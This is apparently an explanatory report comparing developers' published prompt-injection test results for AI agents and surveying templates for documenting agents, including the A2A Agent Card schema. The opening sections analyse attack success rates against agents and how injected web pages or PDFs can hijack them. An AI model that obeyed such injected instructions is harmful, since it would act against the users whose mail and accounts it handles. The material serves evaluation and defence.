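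| Opus 4.8, in the Opus 5 card | Browser | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Professional red-teamers | Off; auto mode | Attempts: 31.5%; 0.08%. Scenarios: 63%; 0.8% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Professional red-teamers | Off; auto mode | Attempts: 3.70%; 0%. Scenarios: 8.5%; 0% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Coding, desktop and tools (Gray Swan) | 28 scenarios | 1,130 fixed attacks | Off | One attempt: 0.2%. Within 15: 2.0% |
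| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Connectors; search and function calls | Not published | Known attacks | Not stated | 0.0%; 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Several agent environments | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 3.77% of attempts, on average |

Anthropic probably made its browser test harder between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, which would explain why Opus 4.8 looks a hundred times easier to attack in the table's browser rows. On the newer test, according to VentureBeat, attackers succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, a sister model of Opus 4.6.

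OpenAI deliberately made its test for Operator hard by using scenarios that older versions had fallen for, so the 62% does not estimate how often a web page would hijack an unprotected agent. Neither 62% nor 47% is a whole number of scenarios out of 31, so OpenAI probably ran each scenario several times and averaged the results. OpenAI's reviewers considered only one of the remaining failures truly worrying, and the monitor caught it.

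The table does not include Google. VentureBeat compared four developers' disclosures in spring 2026 and found that Google claimed stronger resistance for Gemini 3 but gave no injection figure. Meta's figures measure its guardrails rather than any particular agent. The guardrails cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks.

A buyer can learn little from one figure, as Sol's results show. OpenAI's own tests found attack success rates of 0%, 9.0% and 3.77%. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. Even the ranking of OpenAI's three models changes between tests. In the August agent tests, Luna was the most resistant, at 2.94%, and Sol the least. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol did best of the three and Luna worst, at 43.9%.

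That benchmark is the closest thing to a common measure, since every model faces the same attacks and Gray Swan built it with several developers and two government institutes. But Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have safeguards. It also treats the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable, because that model was a target in the competition that produced the attacks. Opus 5 came first in a table that Anthropic published, but any safeguards on the other models would have narrowed its lead.

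### 17.8% once, 78.6% in 200 attempts

If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would practically always get through:

1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 10⁻¹⁷

Anthropic reports 78.6%. The figures differ because 78.6% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked. The Opus 5 card gives 14 scenarios for the desktop test, so at least one attempt worked in 11 of them, and all 200 failed in each of the other three.

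The successes must have been concentrated in some scenarios, because it would be next to impossible for three of the 14 to have none if all were equally vulnerable. If the 17.8% is an average over all attempts, as in the later card, attackers succeeded about 23% of the time in the other 11 scenarios (17.8 × 14 ÷ 11). In each of the three with no successes, the true rate was probably below about 1.5%, since a higher rate would have produced at least one success in 200 independent attempts at least 95% of the time.

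With safeguards on, attacks succeeded at least once in eight of the 14 scenarios (57.1%), and about 17% of the time in those eight. No attack succeeded in the other six, at least within 200 attempts. The expense agent's risk depends heavily on which group the finance website and the mailbox resemble. Without safeguards, an attacker facing the weaker group would need only four or five tries on average, and the published averages don't show what made those scenarios weak.

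The attempts may not have been independent, because an adaptive attacker builds each one on the last and can waste many tries on a bad idea. A different attacker might have broken the three survivors. Anthropic, however, argues that real attacks would succeed less often, because its test scenarios were simple, the agent could always find the attack, and the attacker had trained specifically against Claude.

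Opus 5's desktop results are even more concentrated. Attackers succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%), all in the same scenario. The success rate in that scenario was 7.5%, about 14 times the published average.

### What zero out of 129 rules out

No attack in the browser test succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. If attackers could really break a share p of such scenarios, the chance of seeing none broken in 129 would be (1 − p)¹²⁹:

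| True share of scenarios that attackers can break | Chance of seeing 0 in 129 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 27% |
| 2.3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.1% |

The result is strong evidence against a rate of 5% and weak evidence against 1%. The usual summary is that the rate is below 2.3% with 95% confidence. A 1% rate could still be serious, because an attacker who sends the same fake invoice to the agents of 500 companies can expect about five successes.

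Using all 1,290 attempts to claim an upper limit of 0.23% would be wrong because that calculation assumes the attempts are independent. In this test too, the successes were concentrated. Without safeguards, attackers broke only 11 scenarios, but they succeeded in about 43% of their attempts on those. Running the same 129 scenarios without extended thinking also gave zero successes, but that doesn't double the evidence.

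The 2.3% is also valid only if the 129 scenarios are like a random sample of what the agent will meet in use. Anthropic picked them by hand and made sure the model saw every attack, so they are probably harsher than an ordinary inbox. But no calculation from these scenarios covers kinds of attack nobody had thought of yet, or an attacker with more than ten tries.

Auto mode probably accounts for most of the result that The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes to the model. Mythos 5, which attackers beat in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards, also scored zero with auto mode on, and Opus 4.8 went from 81 broken scenarios to one. Opus 5 is much harder to attack than either of them on its own, but the three models' results with auto mode are too close to show a difference.

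### What a comparable report would contain

A reader could compare two agents if both developers published the following:

1. The exact model version, the product and its default settings. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT gets a new version of Sol while Codex and ChatGPT Work keep the July one, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" names two models.
2. The kind of work tested, and what the agent could reach and do.
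3. The number of scenarios and how the testers chose them.
4. The number of attempts in each scenario and how many succeeded there, which would make the concentration visible.
5. Who or what the attacker was, and whether it had practised on this model. It also matters whether the developer trained the model on the same attacker's output, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red and GPT-5.6.
6. Results for every combination of safeguards that users can actually run.
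7. False alarms, and how many ordinary tasks the agent still finished.
8. What counted as a success, who graded it, and an earlier model's result on the same test.

Anthropic already publishes much of what is on this list, though not the successes in each scenario. OpenAI did not even publish the number of cases behind its ChatGPT Agent and July GPT-5.6 results. It does warn that its figures for older models come from recent versions of those models. That may be why GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for resisting connector attacks in its own card, according to VentureBeat, but 1.000 in the GPT-5.6 card.

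Old tests also stop being informative. OpenAI's latest model resists over 97% of the attacks in several of its benchmarks for browsing and developer tools, according to The Hacker News (2026). A developer that replaces such a test should also run the old model on the new test, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8.

There are good reasons to keep the attacks themselves secret. OpenAI withheld the details of what outside security firms had found in ChatGPT Agent to avoid helping future attackers. An attack that works on one model often works on others, so publishing it could endanger other companies' users. This applies especially to Gray Swan's benchmark, which consists of attacks that carried over particularly well. Secrecy also keeps developers from training on the test. But these reasons don't justify leaving out the number of scenarios or attempts, which would be of little use to an attacker.

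Keeping benchmark details secret can prevent even developers from explaining their models' results. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking and 14.8% of the time without it, the opposite of the pattern in previous Claude models. Anthropic could not find out why because Gray Swan had not shared the scenarios or the model's responses with it.

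## What fields do researchers propose for documenting agents?

Each developer decides what goes into its own system card, which is one reason the figures in different cards can rarely be compared. Several researchers have instead proposed templates with the same fields for every agent. These templates also make missing information visible, because it leaves a field empty.

### The cards of the AI Agent Index

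Among these proposals, only the AI Agent Index has completed cards for a wide range of commercial products. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 fields for each of their 30 agents. Four of the 45 only show why an agent qualified for the survey, such as how often people search for it online. The other 41 fall into six categories:

- Product overview: name, developer's description, release date, advertised use, price, customers, website and type of agent.
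- Company and accountability: developer, legal entity, place of incorporation, whether it operates for profit, parent company, terms and policies, safety framework, and compliance with standards.
- Technical capabilities: models, documentation, what the agent can read, what it can do, memory, user interface, the roles a user can play, and which components are open.
- Autonomy and control: level of autonomy, which actions need the user's approval, how she can follow a run, how she can stop it, and usage statistics.
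- Ecosystem interaction: how the agent identifies itself to people and to websites, which protocols it supports, and whether it obeys websites' rules for bots.
- Safety, evaluation and impact: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks tested, internal results, outside testing, benchmark scores, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents.

Seven of the paper's authors filled in the cards from public sources. Each handled a particular set of fields across all 30 agents to keep the entries consistent, and another annotator reviewed every entry. Entries average 14 words.

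The annotators wrote "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something was absent. Suppose the employee's company is choosing between two expense agents. If the sandboxing field for one is "None", the company knows that it must isolate the agent itself. If the field is "None found", the company should ask the developer. Using one label for both would make a developer that tests carefully but publishes nothing look the same as one that doesn't test, and would make gaps in the survey look like proof of bad practice. Staufer and colleagues are careful about this with the Chinese companies in the survey, which may follow standards without documenting it publicly.

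However, "None" is hard for an outsider to justify because public sources rarely prove that something doesn't exist. Outsiders usually need a statement from the developer or a visible feature of the product. For known incidents, even the developer could only report that it had not heard of any. The "None found" in that field of the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry is therefore not evidence of a clean record. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a newer project on reporting test results, applies the same idea to missing fields. Its website, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, treats an absent field as "a claim not made" rather than an error.

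Staufer and colleagues found that companies describe their products much more fully than their safety work. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with 92 of the 1,110 other fields (8%). Business platforms had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat agents at 44%. At most four of the 30 agents had agent-specific system cards. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 25 agents had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had no information on outside testing. Claude Code is the only agent with all eight safety fields filled, but four of its entries rely on a model's system card, so the count of 135 probably understates the problem.

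A full card can also mislead. According to the memory field in the ChatGPT Agent entry, the agent can use chat history and stored memories, but according to the guardrails field, OpenAI disabled memory at launch. Both may have been true at different times, but the entry doesn't show which applied on the survey's cutoff date. The approval field records that the agent asks before certain steps, such as buying the items in a cart. It doesn't cover how often the agent fails to ask, which OpenAI's recall figures measure.

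The cards are also difficult to compare directly over time, because only nine fields are unchanged from the 2024 edition.

### Templates for developers

Urteaga-Reyesvera and Lopez Murphy (2025), in *Agent Cards*, proposed a template that developers fill in for their own agents. They presented it at the workshops of the Mexican International Conference on Artificial Intelligence (MICAI). The template has 13 rows: version, name, role, inputs, outputs, memory, tools, communication, monitoring, governance, versioning, known limitations and evaluation. The versioning row includes a hash of the prompt, a short code computed from the prompt's text. The code changes whenever someone edits the prompt, so a company could see that a supplier had reworded the expense agent's instructions even if the supplier kept them secret.

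The worked example is TaxBot, an assistant for tax questions and filing. It may draft client emails and open case tickets without asking, but it needs approval to submit a tax return or change a client's profile. It keeps session summaries for 30 days and masks personal data on receipt. The expense agent's owner would want this kind of information, and it fits on one page.

The example also shows that a neat card can leave basic questions unanswered. Two of TaxBot's three tools are read-only and the third extracts data from PDF files, so none of them could submit a return. Either the card omits a tool or the approval rule covers an action the agent can't take. The evaluation entry gives targets, such as a hallucination rate below 1%, although the template calls for results and the date of the last test. The red-teaming entry lists prompt injection and two kinds of fraud but gives no results,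 so a reader can't tell whether a prompt injection attack would work.

Exgentic's *Agent Cards*, a template on Hugging Face, starts from benchmark scores. Its premise is that two agents with the same score can differ greatly in cost, design and the ways they fail. Suppose two expense agents each complete 90% of their claims correctly. One saves the remaining 10% as drafts, and the other submits them with wrong amounts. Both would get the same score, but an employee using them would notice the difference.

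An Exgentic card puts an agent's description and its evaluation scores in the same file. A machine-readable header lists the agent's name, version, developers, licence, code repository and models. Seven sections for human readers cover agent details, architecture, models, supported environments, evaluation results, limitations, and instructions for running the agent. The architecture section describes planning, memory, tools and error recovery, and the results section reports cost and failures as well as performance. Having these details alongside the scores could help explain discrepancies such as the gap between the two WebVoyager scores of OpenAI's agent. But the card has no section on permissions, approvals or sandboxing, which affect safety more than they affect scores.

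Governments have begun to offer templates too. The US Department of Energy calls its *Agent Card Template* "the basic unit of documentation for your agents". The template is part of GEAR, a platform of educational resources for the department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. The department promises more documentation soon and warns that its examples may be out of date or not approved for new use. It also tells readers to check that they have the latest "model card", so it seems to have reused text written for models.

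### A shared vocabulary for health agents

Developers may interpret the same field in a plain-language template differently. One may write the name of a model under "model", another the job the model does, and a third the service that hosts it. Li and Tao (2026), in *AGENT-O*, try to prevent this with an ontology, a formal vocabulary of categories and relationships that software can search. They work at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, and designed it for agents used in health care.

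AGENT-O separates a model's role, its specification and its deployment. In the expense agent, the role might be "reads receipts", the specification would be a named model version, and the deployment would be the service and settings used in a particular run. Someone investigating a wrong claim could then search for every run that used the same deployment. AGENT-O also distinguishes what an agent writes from the actions it proposes.

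A card in this format uses the vocabulary to describe one agent system's workflow and tools, clinical use, evaluation, provenance, governance and limitations. The governance terms include human review, escalation, overrides and incidents, and the clinical terms include excluded uses. The vocabulary has 252 categories and 198 types of relationship between them, so few people would want to fill in a card by hand.

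Li and Tao tested the vocabulary on their own example data and on three published systems, and it could describe all three. This shows that AGENT-O can express such facts, but not that a busy developer would enter them correctly. They then measured how much of this information researchers already publish. GPT-5.1 read 279 papers on health agents and scored each on five topics, giving full marks where the information was present, half marks where it was partial and none where it was missing.

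| Topic | Weight | Papers with partial or missing information | Papers with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime and architecture | 25% | 84.6% | 12.3% |
| Evaluation | 25% | 25.8% | 3.3% |
| Provenance and reproducibility | 20% | 78.1% | 10.1% |
| Governance and safety | 20% | 82.8% | 19.7% |
| Benchmark process | 10% | 29.8% | 4.8% |

The percentages leave out papers to which a topic did not apply. Most of the shortfalls in the third column are partial. A paper with full marks for evaluation and benchmark process and half marks for the other three topics would score 67.5 out of 100, which is the median. Researchers apparently report how they tested an agent more fully than they describe the agent itself. Companies in the AI Agent Index do roughly the reverse, describing the product well and the safety tests badly, and neither group documents safety measures well.

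The scores are rough because the labels were not cross-checked by several human reviewers, and the papers came from two earlier reviews rather than a systematic search. Li and Tao also stress that a high score reflects thorough reporting and does not mean the agent is safe.

### Rules instead of descriptions

Mavračić criticizes all such documents for describing an agent without binding it. A Policy Card instead states what one deployed agent must and must not do. It is a JSON file with ten required sections: metadata, scope, applicable policies, controls, obligations, monitoring, performance thresholds, change management, links to legal and technical standards, and references.

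Each rule in the controls section specifies who is acting, the action, the thing acted on, a condition and an effect, which is to allow the action, deny it or escalate it to a person. For the expense agent, a company could allow claims below a certain amount with a receipt attached, escalate larger ones and deny any change to the bank account for reimbursements. Compliance specialists write the rules, and engineers make sure the system follows them without having to interpret the law themselves.

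Mavračić's most detailed example is a bank's payment agent. These are three of its rules:

| Effect | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Allow | Identity check passed, risk score below 0.70, amount up to 2,000, payee not new |
| Escalate | Risk score of 0.70 or more, or a new payee and an amount of 1,000 or more, or signs of an unusual device or location |
| Deny | Identity check failed, or a match on a sanctions list, or signs of fraud or tampering |

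The rules are precise enough to check, but they have gaps. An otherwise clean payment of 2,500 to a familiar payee is too large for the first rule and doesn't trigger the other two. A clean payment of 500 to a new payee also matches none of them. The full card may have further rules for these cases, or the bank's software may block any payment that no rule allows. But the format's validation program checks things like dates, required sections and permitted effects, and none of the checks Mavračić lists would find a payment that no rule covers.

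*The Agentic Automation Canvas* (Lobentanzer, 2026) proposes a document that users and developers fill in together before anyone builds the agent. It covers the project's definition, the users' expectations, feasibility, governance, access to data, and outcomes. The users must put numbers on the benefits they expect and subtract the time people will spend on oversight. If the expense agent saves six minutes on each claim and the employee spends two minutes checking it, the net benefit is four minutes. None of the other templates includes the time spent on oversight, though it affects how carefully people will check the agent's work.

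### What practitioners asked for

In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) asked people who oversee agents in large companies what they need. They interviewed 10 governance practitioners and experts at companies expanding their use of agents, and combined the interviews with a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance.

The practitioners wanted a card that works like a nutrition label. It would list the owner or deployer, the developer, a risk assessment, inputs and outputs, the agent's abilities and expected behaviour, and its level of autonomy. It would also name the tools and other agents the agent interacts with, and include "evidence of least privilege", the security principle that a program should have only the access it needs for its task.

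They asked for this evidence because agents often run with all the access of the person who created them. One interviewee in health care worried that staff without access to patient records could read them through a colleague's agent. Likewise, if the employee shares her expense agent with a colleague, he may be able to use it to find out what is in her mail.

To judge whether an agent has least privilege, a reader has to know which permissions its task requires as well as which it has been granted. Comparing the permissions granted with those the agent has used would provide some evidence. If the expense agent can send mail but has not needed to in three months, the company should probably remove that permission.

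The case for cards rests on the ten interviews. The survey asked what would make executives trust an agent's decisions. In it, 80.2% rated safeguards that automatically block policy violations "critical" or "highly critical", and 76.1% rated audit trails that way. Elsayed and Jones report only the 40% who rated human oversight highly critical, so it can't be ranked against the other two. They describe their method in a single sentence and don't explain how they recruited anyone. Both work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they thank the company's experts for shaping the findings, so some of the interviewees may have been colleagues. The requests may still be reasonable, but ten interviews can't show how common they are.

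### The fields side by side

| | AI Agent Index | MICAI template | Exgentic template | AGENT-O | Policy Cards | Card in Elsayed and Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who fills it in | Outside researchers | Developer | Developer | People or software | Compliance staff of the company using the agent | Software, from the agent platform |
| Who is responsible | Developer, legal entity, parent company | Owner, in the example only | Developers | Accountable parties | Owner of the policy | Owner or deployer, developer |
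| Models and versions | Models available | Version, prompt hash, software components | Agent version, models and their use | Role, specification, deployment | Version of the policy, links to other cards | No field |
| Tools and actions | What the agent reads and does | Tools and their purpose | Tools | Tools, outputs, proposed actions | Actions allowed, denied or escalated | Abilities, tools, other agents |
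| Permissions | No separate field | Access control | No field | Permitted uses of data | Conditions on each action | Evidence of least privilege |
| Autonomy and approval | Level 1–5, actions that need approval | Approval policies | No field | Human review, escalation | Escalation rules | Level of autonomy |
| Memory | Type of memory | Short-term and long-term | Part of architecture | Memory and context | No field | No field |
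| Stopping and containing | Stop button, sandbox | No field | No field | Overrides, fallback | Plan for reversing policy changes | No field |
| Tests | Risks tested, inside and outside results | Benchmarks, date, results | Performance, cost, failures | Studies, metrics, failures | Targets and automatic failures | Live performance figures |
| Limits and incidents | Known incidents | Known limitations | Known failures | Limitations, incidents | No field | No field |

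The most useful card for the expense agent would combine fields from several of these. The Index has the best fields for stopping the agent, the MICAI template for noticing changes, and Policy Cards for approvals. Only the card from the interviews has a field for proof that the agent's access is no wider than necessary.

### Few signs of use

There is little evidence that anyone uses these templates. Exgentic's had 27 downloads on Hugging Face in a month, but downloads are a poor measure of use, since people can download a template without completing a card, or copy it without downloading it again. The software package for the MICAI template is at version 0.1.1. Mavračić lists adoption by institutions as future work, and the card in Elsayed and Jones is a prototype.

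Lobentanzer reports using the canvas in many projects, from bioinformatics to chatbots for patients, but his team is involved in them. Other uses are hard to count because the tool runs in the user's browser and keeps no central record. The Index's cards cover products from many companies, but its own researchers wrote all of them. None of the researchers reports that an outside developer has completed a card for its own product. Model cards, by comparison, are common on Hugging Face.

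### Should developers or outsiders fill in the fields?

Developers know things that outsiders can't find out. For example, only OpenAI could run Operator without its safeguards to count its errors. Developers who answer a card's questions themselves, as Gebru and colleagues wanted for datasheets, may also notice a problem in time to fix it before release.

But a developer can leave out whatever looks bad. The Index notes that Perplexity publishes the names its bots use to identify themselves to websites, and that Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, found Perplexity crawlers hiding their identity. A card written by Perplexity would probably have included only the first fact. Developers are also unlikely to write "None found" about their own safety tests.

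Outsiders who document agents depend on what developers publish and on developers' willingness to correct mistakes. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks, over Christmas and New Year, to comment on their draft entries. About 23% responded, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments, so developers have not meaningfully confirmed most of the entries. The annotators disagreed on only 37 of 1,350 fields, but one person was reviewing another's work, and agreement reached this way is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between two people who fill in the same card separately.

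Elsayed and Jones suggest that software should generate the cards from the agent platform. Software can list the current tools, permissions and versions more reliably than a person can, and update the list daily, but it can't decide what the agent is for or which failures matter.

Different parties should therefore fill in different fields. Software can supply the configuration, and the developer can supply the intended use, test results and known limits. The company that deploys the agent has to state its approval rules, because with products like HubSpot's each customer sets its own. Outsiders are most useful for recording what is missing and repeating tests. Each entry would need to show who made it, and signed credentials, as in the AgentFacts proposal, could help with this. None of the proposals compares a developer's card with an outsider's card for the same agent, so it is unknown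 how much the two would differ.

### Is a description enough without binding rules?

A description may be enough for a buyer choosing between products, but it doesn't restrain the agent afterwards. The confirmation policy in OpenAI's workplace tests more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's harmful outcomes, which supports Mavračić's view that agents need explicit rules. Some harmful outcomes remained, so telling the model the rules doesn't ensure that it follows them.

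Mavračić allows two ways of checking an agent's actions against the card. A gateway, which is separate software between the agent and the payment system, can check each action, or the agent can read the card and check itself. Only the gateway would still work if a prompt injection had taken control of the model. The paper includes example cards and test scenarios but no figures on how often either method stops a forbidden action.

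Lobentanzer doesn't want his canvas enforced, because he expects a project's plans to change during development. He treats Policy Cards as a later step, and the canvas can link to one. The two proposals don't really conflict, since a company can discuss its expectations freely early on and still forbid certain payments later.

People can test rules directly, unlike descriptions such as "The agent has appropriate safeguards," which don't specify a behavior to check. Mavračić proposes running an agent on simulated cases to check whether each rule takes effect. For example, a tester could send the expense agent a claim above the limit and see whether the claim reaches a manager.

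But a rule can only cover actions that the enforcing software recognises, so someone must first describe the tools accurately. A rule against changing a bank account can block a tool built for that purpose. The expense agent, however, works through a browser, where changing the account is a click much like any other. The gateway would have to work out from the web page what the click would do.

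## What does an A2A Agent Card tell another program?

Research agent cards are mainly for people, but when one agent hands a job to another, there may be no person reading. Suppose a booking agent has bought a train ticket for the employee and needs the expense agent to claim the cost. The booking agent has to find the expense agent, check whether it handles receipts, and connect to it. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, defines agent discovery as finding agents, tools and services and learning what they can do.

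Without a common standard, engineers had to write connecting code for each pair of agents, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Ten agents that all need to work together form 45 pairs. Under A2A, each agent publishes one file in a standard place and accepts jobs in a standard form.

A2A's designers assumed that the agent at the other end is opaque. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the client (the program requesting the job) can't see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. It gets a card, an ID for the job and progress reports. The card therefore holds little beyond what a client needs to choose an agent and connect to it.

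### From an address to a task

For the train ticket, the exchange would go like this:

1. The booking agent gets an address for the expense agent. A user can supply it, an engineer can write it into the settings, or it can come from a registry, which is a catalogue of agents.
2. The booking agent requests the file `/.well-known/agent-card.json` from that address. Clients try this path first, so it also works for an agent they have never dealt with.
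3. The booking agent's software copies the free text in the card into its own model's context. The model decides whether the expense agent suits the job.
4. The software goes down the card's list of interfaces, which are addresses with a message format, and takes the first one it can use. If it can use none of them, the attempt fails.
5. The booking agent logs in with one of the methods named in the card. It has to obtain the actual key or token elsewhere.
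6. It sends a message such as "File a claim for the attached ticket", with a header for the A2A version. If the header is missing, the expense agent has to treat the request as version 0.3.
7. The expense agent either answers directly or opens a task with an ID. By default, the booking agent's call waits until the task ends or needs input. For longer jobs it can check back at intervals, receive a stream of updates or register an address for notifications.

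A person still has to act before step 1, because A2A has no search function. Its *agent discovery* page describes registries as one option but notes that the protocol defines no standard way to query them. The steps themselves don't require a person. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) stress in *We Have All the Cards* that a client can fetch a card and choose an agent without human review.

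If the expense agent reaches a step that needs a credential or a person's consent, it can pause the task in a state called "auth required" and explain why. The booking agent can pass the question up to the employee, but it can also answer or refuse on its own. As Ghumare points out, the specification rules out treating the pause itself as permission. A client can also cancel a task until it ends, but a cancel request returns an error once the expense agent has submitted the claim and closed the task. Developers can use these features to build a confirmation gate and a stop button, but the card has no field for whether the agent ever pauses for approval.

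### The fourteen fields

The A2A project defines its messages in an authoritative schema file and generates the JSON version from it, according to A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents each field of the version 1 schema and lists the same eight required and six optional fields as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues. The last column shows which fields they judge to contain natural language that a client's model reads.

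| Field | Required | Content | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | Yes | The agent's name | Yes |
| `description` | Yes | What the agent is for | Yes |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Yes | Addresses, each with a message format and an A2A version | No |
| `version` | Yes | The agent's version number | No |
| `capabilities` | Yes | Optional protocol features that the agent supports | No |
| `defaultInputModes` | Yes | Types of data it accepts | No |
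| `defaultOutputModes` | Yes | Types of data it returns | No |
| `skills` | Yes | The jobs it does, each with an ID, name, description and keywords | Yes |
| `provider` | No | The name and website of the organisation behind it | Yes |
| `documentationUrl` | No | A link to more documentation | No |
| `securitySchemes` | No | Ways to log in | No |
| `securityRequirements` | No | Which of those ways a client must use | No |
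| `signatures` | No | Digital signatures on the card | No |
| `iconUrl` | No | A link to an icon | No |

The last column is slightly too narrow, because the schema also allows a human-readable description for every declared extension and login method. Whether a model sees those descriptions depends on how much of the card the client's software passes on.

Two of the card's field names are easy to misread. One is `capabilities`. People who discuss AI risk use the word for what a system is able to do, such as writing an exploit. In the card, it covers whether the agent can stream updates, whether it can send notifications, whether it has an extended card, and which extensions it supports. These entries are commitments. If a card doesn't indicate support for notifications, the agent has to return a specific error when a client tries to set them up. A client can test this part of the card with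 a single request, but it would take many expense claims to find out how often the expense agent misreads an amount.

The two "security" fields describe how to log in. The schema allows five methods: an API key, standard web authentication, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect and mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. These methods help protect the expense agent from strangers, but they don't limit what the agent might do to the employee. Both fields are optional, so an agent that anybody can use without logging in can have a valid card. OAuth comes closest to describing permissions, because a card can list its scopes, the named portions of access that a client may ask for. But those scopes limit the booking agent's access to the expense agent and don't describe the expense agent's own access to the mailbox and the finance website.

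The login may not identify the person making the request, either. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, moved parts of their assistant behind A2A and described the result in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. They found that A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about an answer's source for a second person to check it. They would still choose A2A. The missing identity would be a serious problem for the expense agent, which needs it to search the right person's mail.

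The skills listed on the card come closest to describing what the agent does. Google Cloud's documentation defines a skill as something the agent is "likely to succeed at", but the schema has no field for a success rate, so the provider decides what counts as likely. Ghumare compares the example requests listed under a skill to product copy, since they influence whether another agent sends work. A2A has no fixed vocabulary for skills, so "File an expense claim" and "reimburse travel costs" may mean the same thing, and the client's model has to infer whether they do.

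### A card for the expense agent

This card contains all eight required fields and two optional ones. The address is a placeholder.

```json
{
  "name": "Expense Agent",
  "description": "Finds travel receipts in an employee's mail and files claims for them.",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://expenses.example.com/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
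    }
  ],
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "capabilities": {
    "streaming": false,
    "pushNotifications": true,
    "extendedAgentCard": true
  },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/pdf"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "file-claim",
      "name": "File an expense claim",
      "description": "Reads a receipt and submits a claim on the finance website.",
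      "tags": ["expenses", "receipts", "travel"],
      "examples": ["File a claim for the attached train ticket."]
    }
  ],
  "securitySchemes": {
    "companyLogin": { "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" } }
  },
  "securityRequirements": [
    { "schemes": { "companyLogin": {} } }
  ]
}
```

| Lines | What the booking agent can do with them | What the employee still wouldn't know |
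|---|---|---|
| `name` | Show her which agent it is using | Whether another agent has the same name |
| `description` | Let its model judge whether this is the right agent | That the agent can open her medical letters as well as her receipts |
| `url` | Send requests to this address | Whether the agent runs in a sandbox |
| `protocolBinding`, `protocolVersion` | Write messages in a format the agent understands | Nothing relevant to safety is missing here |
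| `version` | Notice a new release, if the provider changes the number | Which model and system prompt are in 2.3.0 |
| `streaming`, `pushNotifications` | Register for a notification and disconnect | Whether anyone notifies her before a claim goes in |
| `extendedAgentCard` | Ask for a fuller card after logging in | What that card adds |
| `defaultInputModes` | Attach the ticket as a PDF | How the agent handles instructions hidden in a PDF |
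| `defaultOutputModes` | Process the result as structured data | Whether the amount in the result is right |
| `skills` | Match "claim for this ticket" to a job on offer | How often the agent makes mistakes, and whether it asks her first |
| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | Present a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it | That the agent acts in her own logged-in session |

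The `provider` field is optional, so the booking agent could delegate the claim without learning who runs the expense agent. If the field is filled in, it gives only a name and a website, so an employee with a disputed claim would have to look for a contact address on that website.

Some cards don't follow the schema closely. Input and output modes are supposed to be media types such as `text/plain`, but a sample card that Ghumare takes from the project's own code uses `text` and `task-status`, which aren't media types. A program that checks only whether the required fields are present would accept this card.

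### More detail after logging in

The public card has to be open to everyone, because it tells clients how to get a token. But a provider may not want strangers to see everything its agent can do. For example, a company might not advertise that its expense agent can also approve other people's claims. A2A therefore allows an extended card, which the agent sends only to logged-in clients that make a separate request, `GetExtendedAgentCard`.

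An extended card can list more skills than the public card or describe them more frankly, but it uses the same format, so it has no additional fields for memory, approvals or test results. The public card could link to a system card through `documentationUrl`, although the schema doesn't specify what kind of documentation belongs there.

### Could an extension add the safety fields?

According to A2A Protocol's *Extensions* page, anyone can define and publish an extension to add what the schema lacks. An agent declares each extension under `capabilities` with a unique identifying address, and can add a description, settings and a flag for whether clients must support it. *Extensions in A2A* describes how the project governs the extensions it hosts. The project's steering committee recommends the official ones.

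The company could define an approvals extension, with a setting for the amount above which the expense agent asks the employee for approval. If the company marked the extension as required, every client would have to understand and comply with it, which would shut out any booking agent whose makers had never heard of it. If the extension were optional, most clients would probably ignore it. An approvals extension would become useful only after many agents and clients had adopted the same one.

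Existing extensions mostly serve other purposes. A2UI, a project for agent-generated user interfaces, publishes an extension that lets an agent declare which interface components it can use. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes one by Twilio, a communications company, that adds an agent's response time to the card so that a voice service can choose a fast enough model. A provider could add an error rate in the same way, though the reader would need to know how the provider had measured it.

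Google also describes a traceability extension that returns a record of the tools and other agents called during a job. If the expense agent called a currency converter that also supported the extension, the expense agent's record could include the converter's. These records help with monitoring and logging, property 11 on the list of twelve, but the card only shows that they are available.

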